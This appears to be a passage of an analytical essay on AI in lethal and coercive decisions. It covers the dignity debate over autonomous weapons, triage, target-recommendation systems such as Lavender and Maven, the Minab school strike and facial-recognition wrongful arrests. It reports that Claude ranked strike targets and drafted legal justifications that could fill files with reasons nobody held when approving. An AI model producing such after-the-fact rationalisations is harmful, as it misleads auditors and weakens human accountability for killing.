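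The other common objection is that ordinary weapons violate dignity just as much. Firing an artillery shell takes less information about the victims than any classifier uses. Ozlem Ulgen argued that killing without facing the enemy creates a hierarchy of human dignity, and Heller answered that this is an objection to all modern warfare, including high-altitude bombing and snipers. Defenders of the dignity argument can accept that, or they can reply that a gunner who shells a trench makes no judgement about any individual, whereas a target list identifies a particular man as someone who may be killed. But it is hard to see why a civilian should prefer to be shelled. At most, the dignity argument shows that machine selection is worse than a careful human decision, not that it is worse than an artillery barrage.

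Some writers care more about what killing does to the killer. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that humanitarian norms weaken when no combatant carries the mental burden of killing. Heller replies that human killers do not always carry much of this burden, and that people who activate a machine may carry some. Heller cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat.

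Peter Asaro and others value the human ability to choose not to kill. Heller thinks sparing a lawful target out of compassion can have bad consequences, and that soldiers who feel compassion also feel anger and stress. But compassion also matters when an order is unlawful, because soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in a massacre. A commander whose machines do whatever their settings allow is less likely to face such refusals.

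### *Magnifica Humanitas* and responsibility between persons

Leo XIV makes a religious version of these arguments in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical on artificial intelligence. In paragraph 198, he rejects the idea that machines could be moral agents that tell right from wrong more consistently than people. He says moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person, and cannot be reduced to calculation. He concludes that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

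Read literally, this rule would also forbid an automatic gun that destroys incoming missiles, because destroying a missile is irreversible. He presumably means irreversible harm to people, but even then the rule covers much more than weapons.

Paragraph 200 sets out three requirements for war. People must be able to retrace how a decision was made, so that blame does not fall on "the machine". Lethal force must stay under effective, self-aware and responsible human control, and not pass to "opaque or automated processes". States must also agree on a shared framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians. Because of the word "or", the second requirement excludes a weapon that fires automatically, even if anyone can read the rule it follows. It arguably also excludes an opaque list of targets, even if an officer approves each name without understanding why it is there. Paragraph 199 adds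 that speed and efficiency should never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision in war.

Leo XIV does not think war would be acceptable even if people did all the selecting. He accepts a right to self-defence in the strictest sense but calls the theory of just war outdated, and he writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. He also fears that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible". Heller partly agrees. He thinks the most persuasive objection to these weapons is that democratic states will go to war more easily when they risk fewer lives, but he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

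The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, reaches a related view without religious premises. She traces "responsibility" to the Latin words for "again" and "to pledge". In her view, being responsible means answering someone who addresses you. Responsibility is therefore a relation between persons, in which the people affected by force count as humans and not as data points. She objects that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on meeting legal requirements, although not everything lawful is ethical.

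The origin of a word proves little about ethics, and a bomber crew has hardly any relationship with the people below. But as a standard, her account adds to answerability a duty to answer to the people who suffer the force, as well as to a commander or a court. An army could keep perfect records of a strike to satisfy the Pope's first requirement and still leave the family of a man it killed with nobody to ask about his death.

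### Frightened soldiers and steady machines

In a hypothetical year, 10,000 innocent drivers approach a road checkpoint where suicide bombers have struck before. Frightened soldiers with seconds to decide shoot 12 of them. A machine could wait longer before firing, because its destruction would cost only money. It would shoot 5 innocent drivers and stop as many bombers as the soldiers do. If the army refuses the machine out of respect for the drivers' dignity, 7 more drivers die.

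The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of this line of thought. He argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a soldier could not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions* (Greipl, 2024) reports the general claim of proponents that machines without anger, fear or rage make fewer errors. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog counters that emotions are indispensable to flexible moral reasoning. Both can be true, since fear may make a soldier shoot a family in a car, and horror at having done so may stop him from shooting the next one.

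The checkpoint case is awkward for arguments based on rights and dignity, because the machine does not sacrifice some drivers to save others. Before setting out, every driver faces a risk of 12 in 10,000 with the soldiers and 5 in 10,000 with the machine, and would presumably choose the machine. A defender of human decisions can answer that the soldiers err because they are in physical danger. An operator watching by camera from a safe place could wait as long as the machine, and a person would still make the decision. This answer works at a checkpoint with a reliable radio link, but not where the enemy jams the link or the attack comes too fast.

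Heller (2025) argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an autonomous weapon should be permitted in a given situation only if it complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state that wants to use it must show that it does. He expects machines to meet this standard in the air and at sea long before they meet it in crowded cities, where they may never do so. Machines can train on far more situations than soldiers can, and training exercises can't give soldiers a realistic fear of death. Heller says he will join the campaign against autonomous weapons if machines never comply better than soldiers.

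Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that such a side-by-side comparison does not help the moral debate, because it matters that machines have no conception of the value of life. Heller asks why this lack should lead to more violence, and whether a dead civilian cares what kind of error killed him. His questions are a stronger objection to the prediction that machines will be crueller than to the claim that people owe one another a certain kind of decision, which is not a prediction.

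The lawyer Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, thinks humans versus machines is the wrong comparison. Armies mostly combine the two, and software that proposes targets influences what people decide. People also influence the software when they label its data, so errors by one contribute to errors by the other. States have not agreed how many errors are tolerable, and an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in the next war. There are also no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, so it is unclear how accurate a machine would have to be to do better.

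Heller accepts some of this but replies that soldiers also meet situations they weren't trained for. Psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and there is extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. He grants that people may trust software too much, but says this does harm only when its recommendations are wrong. When they are right, he says, the problem is a human who overrules them. He would therefore keep humans in the loop only when the weapon is untrustworthy.

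To follow that rule, an army has to know which it is. A navy can usually find out whether its torpedo hit a submarine, but after an attack on a listed man, there may be no independent evidence that he was a fighter. An army that counts him as one because he was on the list will record no errors. Bo's complaint about missing benchmarks is therefore most serious where software selects people. By Heller's own standard, a state that cannot measure its errors has not met its burden of proof and should not use the machine.

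### Labels that contain a judgement

Bo also objects that telling fighters from civilians requires contextual and evaluative judgement as well as object recognition. Heller answers that the law of war mostly relies on what people can see. Soldiers may attack an enemy in uniform even if he has no intention of fighting, and someone who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller allows exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

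His description fits two armies in uniform much better than it fits a list of probable fighters in an inhabited district. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer might drive ammunition to the front one week and harvest onions the next. Someone has to judge whether the driving counts as direct participation and when it ended. Bo notes that in current targeting systems, regular changes of phone number can help to classify a person as a combatant when combined with other indicators. Phone records of these changes cannot establish that the person took part in the fighting.

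| Label | What the data can show | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Person in this photograph | Shape, colour, body heat | Almost nothing |
| Enemy submarine | The sound it makes | Little, once the war has begun |
| Combatant out of uniform | Calls, movements, perhaps a weapon | Which acts count as taking part, and for how long |
| Flight risk | Missed court dates, no fixed address | What counts as flight, and how likely it must be to justify detention |

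The last label comes from criminal courts, where a judge may detain a defendant before trial to prevent an escape. Suppose judges release 100 defendants and 15 miss a court date. Twelve forgot, were ill or had no transport, and three went into hiding. For these same defendants, a program that learns from missed dates can accurately estimate the average risk at 15%, while one that learns from actual flight can accurately estimate it at 3%.

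The rescue software also involves judgement, as Johnson's point about thresholds implies, but nobody needs a theory of rights to say whether a photograph shows a person. If people have settled what "combatant" means, a program might apply the definition more consistently than tired officers. But a high accuracy score means only that the program reproduces the labels people gave it, and those labels may be unjust.

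### Triage

The order of rescue can also determine who dies. Two climbers lie injured on different faces of a mountain, and there is one helicopter. Marco has an 80% chance of survival if the crew fetch him first and 60% if they fetch him second. Paul has a 50% chance if fetched first and 10% if fetched second.

A program that ranks casualties by their chance of survival sends the helicopter to Marco. Marco then has a 0.8 chance of surviving and Paul has 0.1, so an average of 0.9 climbers survive. A program designed to save as many people as possible sends it to Paul. The chances are then 0.5 for Marco and 0.6 for Paul, an average of 1.1 survivors. A third program might favour the younger man. Labelling someone a "priority" involves value judgements as much as labelling someone a "combatant" does, and the result is just as irreversible.

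If the stakes alone made machine selection wrong, triage programs would be as objectionable as target lists. Leo XIV and Susienka would accept something close to that. Leo XIV's ban on entrusting lethal or irreversible decisions to machines makes no exception for rescue, and Susienka includes refusing to pay for life-saving treatment among the decisions that need a human who appreciates the stakes.

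There are still good reasons to treat force as more serious. The rescuers do not kill the man they leave until last, and many people think killing is harder to justify than letting someone die. His family can also see that the crew faced a tragic choice of the kind Danaher describes, since leaving the helicopter on the ground would abandon both climbers. An army can usually hold its fire, and if it does, it wrongs nobody on its list. The difference is smaller when the listed man is about to attack, because other people may die if the army holds its fire, and it is greatest when officers work through names days in advance.

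The climbers could also have agreed to the program before they set out, because neither knew who would need the helicopter more and both gain from a rule that saves more people. Most people living in a district under surveillance have no comparable reason to accept a program that might put them on a list for attack, unless it protects them from something worse, as the machine at the checkpoint would. Triage programs therefore need an open and defensible rule, and someone who can explain it to the family. Selecting someone for force also requires a reason that concerns him in particular, because he could otherwise have been left alone.

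### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested whether the public shares these concerns. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the uses gave the machine increasing control. The lethal uses, in that order, were identifying potential targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

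In every country, respondents rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. Support dropped more between supervised and autonomous use when the use was lethal. Even so, the average rating for the autonomous lethal system fell below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support.

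General attitudes to AI predicted support better than moral objections did. Support across the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a scale of how beneficial people considered AI, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Agreement that machines should never make decisions about life and death was almost unrelated to support (−0.01). It was more strongly related to support for the autonomous lethal system alone, with a standardised association of −0.17, compared with −0.02 for all six uses together, though the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. Contrary to their expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. These are all associations, so they do not show that enthusiasm for AI causes people to support its military use.

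Respondents seemed to object most to removing the human, and less to letting software propose whom or what to attack. The arguments from justification and dignity imply that much of the wrong lies in the proposal itself if nobody weighs it properly. But the survey had no question about lists of people, so some respondents who approved of AI that identifies targets for air strikes may have been thinking of ammunition depots rather than people.

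## AI that recommends targets in war

In the nine-country survey, respondents were more willing to let AI identify potential targets for air strikes than to let it destroy enemy units by itself. Armies call this target-identification software "decision support" because an officer still approves each strike. But the software may have already made most of the decisions before the officer sees a target.

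### From data to strike

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". US doctrine names six: find, fix (pinpoint its location), track, target, engage and assess. When staff plan a strike in advance, they first collect satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Analysts identify what the material shows, and their superiors rank the possible targets. Planners match each target with a weapon, and specialists estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. A commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, weighs that estimate against the expected military gain and approves or refuses the strike.

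Software can enter at every step before the approval.

| Step | What software can do | What this can settle before anyone approves a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Merge images, calls and phone records | Which facts are in the file |
| Identifying | Label a site, vehicle or person | Who or what is a candidate |
| Ranking | Put candidates in order | Which of them an officer ever sees |
| Matching weapons | Pair a target with an aircraft and a bomb | Which options are on the table |
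| Estimating civilian harm | Predict how many people are nearby | Whether the strike seems proportionate |

Suppose a program ranks 10,000 people and an officer has time to consider only the top 50. He reviews each name conscientiously and approves 40. A second program weights the same data differently, and its top 50 has only ten names in common with the first. Suppose the officer applies the same standard to the second list and again approves 40. At least 30 of the people he approved from the first list are not on the second, so whether they are attacked depends on which program his army bought, even though he made a real decision about each name.

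By refusing, he can remove a name from the list, but he can't correct the process that produced it. A target list endangers the people it includes, unlike the rescue software on Monviso, where the danger was to people the software left out.

An estimate of civilian harm can shape a decision less visibly. The officer might refuse any strike likely to kill more than ten civilians. If a program counts eight people in a building where sixteen are asleep, he could approve the strike by faithfully applying his own standard to a number he had no way to check.

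### The officers' account of Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is the most detailed public account of software that picks out people for attack. The Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the article on 3 April 2024, six months into Israel's war against Hamas in Gaza. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

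According to the officers, the army trained a program called Lavender on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program then searched the rest of Gaza's population for similar features, such as belonging to a chat group with a known fighter or changing phones every few months. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter. The number of names on the list depended on the threshold score the army set, which changed during the war.

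One officer said that some civil defence workers were labelled as fighters in Lavender's training data. If so, Lavender could have reproduced those labels perfectly and still listed people who had never fought.

According to +972 Magazine, the officers said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, and that the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. The army gave officers broad approval to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had selected someone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports their claim that a review was often "a rubber stamp" and could last only 20 seconds. Officers reportedly used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

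The Conversation describes two other programs that contributed to the strikes. Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposed buildings as targets, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a listed man had come home, often to his family. The officers said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking fighter. According to their testimony as reported by IMEMC, a Palestinian news outlet, software also miscounted the civilians in each household, and officers sometimes bombed a home at night after the target had left.

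### The Israeli military's denial

Israel's military, the IDF, denied using AI to identify members of armed groups or to predict who belongs to one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also said it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

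Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the part of the IDF's reply about Lavender. The IDF described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

The officers and the IDF agree that the military has software that brings together intelligence on suspected fighters, and that a human approves the strikes. They disagree about whether the software scores people and how carefully anyone reviews the results. Both accounts of the review may be true, since a rule can require independent examination while officers under pressure skip it. Their accounts of the scoring are harder to reconcile because, although a database that cross-references sources could also rank people, the IDF denies using any system that predicts who is a terrorist.

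The testimony deserves weight because the officers described their own work, and some of what they said discredits them. But they are anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to check their accounts against the software or its records. The Guardian's parallel report used the same interviews, so it does not confirm them independently. The US government had not verified the article either, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The 37,000 names, the scores and the 20 seconds therefore remain the officers' claims, which the army disputes. To settle the matter, investigators would need the scores and the logs that show how long each review took.

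### Two hundred and six hours

If the officers' figures are right and every name received a 20-second review, the 37,000 reviews took about 206 hours, which is 26 eight-hour days for one officer. A hundred officers spending an hour on each name would have needed about six and a half weeks. A large army could have managed that, but only by bombing more slowly than it chose to.

Lavender's reported error rate of about 10% must be the share of its list that was wrong, or about 3,700 of 37,000 people. If the program had wrongly flagged 10% of Gaza's roughly one million civilian adults, the list would have had at least 100,000 names. As a share of those civilians, 3,700 mistakes is an error rate of less than 0.4%, so a developer could truthfully report that the program correctly passed over more than 99% of them.

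Officers reportedly arrived at the 10% by checking a few hundred names by hand. With a random sample of 300, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The checkers could also have been wrong about who was a fighter, since they had to rely on the army's own intelligence. Confirming that a target was a man would have removed hardly any of these errors, because male civilians would also pass that check.

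The 3,700 figure is an estimate of how many of the 37,000 people marked for possible strikes were wrongly identified. It is not a death toll, and it leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on correctly identified fighters. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, repeats the claim that the IDF considered the error rate tolerable and finds no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use. If both are true, the army knew roughly how many people it was listing wrongly but not which ones, though it could have looked at each name again.

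### Maven

The United States has been more open about its targeting software. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with software, and this led to the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. According to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, the original idea was a white dot on a digital map that an officer could click to get coordinates, a sort of Google Earth for war. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* reported that the deputy defence secretary was making Maven a permanent programme with stable funding. Every regional US command already used it.

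The system now covers most of the steps in the kill chain. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes how it merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Such drafts may save lawyers time, but they also mean that a file can contain good reasons for a strike that nobody had in mind when approving it. That file would satisfy an auditor without making anyone more accountable for the strike.

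Much of what Maven handles is bases, launchers and ships rather than people, so it is only sometimes a selection system in the strict sense. It was sometimes used that way in Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the targets US and Israeli forces struck with Maven's help on the first day included the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Mislabelling a building can also kill the people inside, just as giving them wrong individual scores can.

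The latest public figures on Maven's accuracy are from 2024. According to Pentagon data cited by Military Times, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then, and the figures cover only recognising objects in images, so they can't be used to work out how often it was wrong in Iran. But they make it hard to assume that it identified objects more accurately than the analysts.

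### The campaign against Iran

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to a White House count.

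Many people worked in parallel, and analysts had prepared some of the targets years before, so these figures do not show that an officer spent 86 seconds on each target. There is no public record of how long reviewers spent on a typical target, how many they rejected or what share the software had proposed. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* says the system was intended to sort 1,000 objects into friend and foe in an hour, which works out at 3.6 seconds per object.

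In the best-documented failure, on the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the Pentagon's unreleased review of the attack.

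The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017, builders had separated it from the base with walls and its own entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the digital tool holding the analyst's note had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. That database continued to list the site as a military facility.

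AI probably did not add the school to the target list. Former officers told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the compound had probably been on a list compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also concludes that public reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school independently.

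AI appears to have mattered in a different way. Officials told Bloomberg that staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the reply from Palantir, Maven's maker, that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in active responsibility. Such a gap can arise even without an autonomous machine if people believe that somebody or something else is checking.

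The officials also blamed cuts in the staff who work to protect civilians and the order to launch an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) had already argued for holding the military responsible. She compares Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. Her comparison shows that an army can make such mistakes repeatedly and call each one tragic. It doesn't establish whether reliance on software made the mistake at Minab more likely, but a commander who relies on a tool for a task it wasn't designed for is still responsible for that choice.

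It is unclear whether commanders requested target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, for the Minab strike. More than two dozen current and former officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and the public cannot compare their accounts with the review itself. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to withhold the report until after the elections. A fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in one other strike, but its report is not binding.

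### Grok and the sworn declaration

In June 2026, a lawsuit over air pollution brought to light a sworn declaration about the US military's use of AI by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The civil rights organisation NAACP was suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over gas turbines that power one of its data centres, and the US government submitted the declaration when it asked the court to dismiss the case. Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, quotes Stanley's statement that "frontier workflows" in Maven had enabled US forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Stanley credited the Grok Gov Model, a version of xAI's language model, with "greatly increased operational efficiency".

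Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used* goes further than Gungor's quotation by saying that the Grok model, rather than Maven's workflows, enabled the 2,000 strikes. The difference matters because Maven first ran on Claude. Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) notes that the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, although it had ended its contracts with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. If the 96 hours were the first four days of the campaign, Grok's part in them may have been small.

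The declaration is good evidence that the Pentagon uses Grok in Maven, since Stanley made it under oath. It is weaker evidence of how much Grok contributed, because the government was trying to persuade a judge that xAI's data centre was vital to national security. The quoted passages do not show whether Grok proposed targets, ranked them, summarised reports or did something else. Stanley named none of the 2,000 targets, so the passages do not connect Grok with the school.

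### The military case

Supporters of these tools point out that people chose targets badly long before AI. Analysts get tired, miss changes between two photographs and cannot read all the information their own agencies have. Software can compare far more material, so an army that uses it may hit fewer wrong buildings and need fewer bombs. Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that people keep final authority over what to strike and when.

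The Minab strike gives this case some support. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that AI can take in much more information than the systems analysts relied on. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence for anything that should disqualify a target. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

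Suppose an army has 10,000 sites on its lists and 100 of them have become schools, clinics or homes. A program compares the sites with recent images and public maps, flags 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Analysts then re-examine 585 sites instead of 10,000. In 495 of those cases, the check takes them some time and delays a strike that turns out to be justified.

This use of AI resembles the search on Monviso, in that people can check what the program flags and a false alarm does little harm. The same classifier is far easier to defend when officers use it to find reasons not to strike than when they use it to find more people to strike. It also shares the rescue software's weakness, since officers may treat the ten sites it misses as cleared and look at them less carefully than before.

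The number of wrong strikes also depends on how armies use the time they save. Suppose software cuts the rate of wrong strikes from 2% to 1%, and commanders use the extra speed to increase strikes from 100 a day to 500. Wrong strikes then rise from two a day to five, despite the lower error rate. A commander might answer that faster strikes shorten the war and save lives overall, but in Iran that had not happened nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

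More accurate missiles also do not help when the target is mislabelled. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of Minab, thought the missiles that hit the school there had almost certainly struck the coordinates they were given.

There is little evidence from actual wars about the effects of these tools. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, notes that military leaders credit Project Maven with much faster targeting but that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the software was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so this does not prove that Maven caused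 the increase. Armies that justify these tools as a way to protect civilians have not yet published a comparison of civilian harm with and without them.

### Support without replacement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict*, a position paper first issued in 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision-support software, by analysing information faster and more widely, may help commanders obey the law and reduce the danger to civilians. It does not ask armies to give up the software, but it warns that relying too much on the analysis can lead to worse decisions and violations of the law, particularly because the software may be biased, unpredictable or impossible to explain.

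Its main argument is that the law of war places duties on people. A commander must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Software can inform these judgements but cannot make them on the commander's behalf. The organisation therefore wants systems that inform people at "human speed" and do not make decisions too fast for people to intervene.

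This position leaves open whether a machine could classify a target better than a person. But it needs a clearer test for whether software informs a judgement or replaces it, since almost every army says that its software only informs. A commander who receives an estimate of eight civilians still makes the proportionality judgement, even if the estimate has in effect determined the answer. On a strict reading of the duty to verify, the commander must also be able to find out where the estimate came from when there is time to ask.

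*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), a review by Anna Nadibaidze, Ingvild Bode and Qiaochu Zhang, offers a more detailed way to apply the distinction. It covers systems used by the United States and in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The researchers point out that international debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, although armies already use AI in many of the decisions that come before an attack. They argue that the quality of the interaction between people and software matters at each step, including whether users have the time, training and information to assess an output critically, and that it is not enough for a human to be formally in the loop.

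The objection to their approach is that it gives a commander no simple rule to follow in a crisis, whereas "a human must approve every strike" is easy to state and audit. But an army can obey that rule and still destroy a school. At Minab, an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site was changing, seven years before anyone approved the strike.

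## AI in arrests, protection decisions and benefit claims

Police and welfare officials also act on names and scores that software supplies, usually under rules that require a human to approve the result. Unlike officers who choose targets in a war, they seldom have to decide within seconds, the people affected can usually object, and courts can reverse mistakes. In the four cases below, these safeguards failed or came too late for many people.

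| Case | What the software produced | What officials did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, United States | A photograph of a possible suspect | Police obtained a warrant and arrested her |
| VioGén, Spain | A rating of the danger a woman faces | Police nearly always kept the rating |
| Robodebt, Australia | An estimate of overpaid benefits | The welfare department demanded the money |
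| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | A risk score for each application | Tax authorities accused parents of fraud |

### From a fake ID to a jail cell

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* describes what followed. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID the woman had used through facial recognition software, which searches a large collection of pictures for the most similar faces. The software returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, as a possible lead.

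West Fargo police passed the match to Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, who sought a nationwide arrest warrant, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The software had matched Lipps to the photograph on a fake ID, which does not necessarily show the person carrying it. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the banks' surveillance photographs. The software had therefore never compared Lipps with the woman in the bank. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports a claim in Lipps's lawsuit that a West Fargo investigator had the same lead as Heck but declined to seek a warrant.

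About a dozen officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, partly because of unrelated probation violations, before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer there produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after the detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges. Lipps had the legal right to dispute the match from the start but, according to her lawsuit, she had lost her home and car by the time her evidence reached anyone who would act on it.

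Fargo's police department at first said it had used the right safeguards. A week later Zibolski apologised and announced new rules (MPR News, *Fargo-Moorhead News*, 2026). Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* notes that the department admitted "a few errors" but did not apologise directly. Lipps sued Heck and the city for $10 million in September 2026 (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). In its reply, the city acknowledged that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. It denied that Heck had relied on the match alone and pointed out that other agencies had run the searches. In December it asked the court to dismiss the suit (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

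This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. The software's maker says that trained officers must corroborate a match, West Fargo can say it passed on only a lead, and Fargo can say it did not run the search. All three statements may be true, but none explains why anyone believed Lipps was the woman in the bank.

### Ignorance, deference and blame

In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Vagle uses the Lipps case to argue that AI helps police avoid accountability, whether or not they mean to. "Agnotology" is the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. Vagle argues that AI tools produce ignorance in two ways. Police cannot see how the software reached its answer, and they stop looking for other information because it gives them a single "best" answer. He also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's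 output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Finally, he argues that people come to treat the software as if it were an agent, so it becomes an "accountability sink" that absorbs the blame for mistakes.

Automation bias is a plausible explanation of what happened to Lipps, though Heck denies it. The software's opacity explains much less. Nobody had to understand the software to look at the surveillance photographs or ask for a bank statement, and Vagle says that basic police work would have exposed the error. In court, Fargo has pointed to other agencies rather than to the software's opacity. It could have done the same if an officer in a neighbouring department had picked out the photograph by eye. Vagle's essay attributes the mistake to West Fargo's police in some places and to Fargo's system in others, although Fargo had no such system. A citizen with a complaint has little chance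 of finding the right person to ask when even a careful critic can confuse the two departments.

A more accurate program would not prevent every arrest of this kind. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) tells the story of Nick, an assistant manager at a supermarket in Jacksonville. A man who was trying to lure a child online sent an undercover officer photographs of Nick he had taken from the internet. Facial recognition correctly identified Nick as the man in the photographs, but police wrongly concluded that he had sent the messages. A judge signed the warrant, prosecutors filed charges, and Nick had to live apart from his children, the youngest seven months old. The case cost the family $45,000 in legal fees and lost wages.

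### At least fifteen arrests

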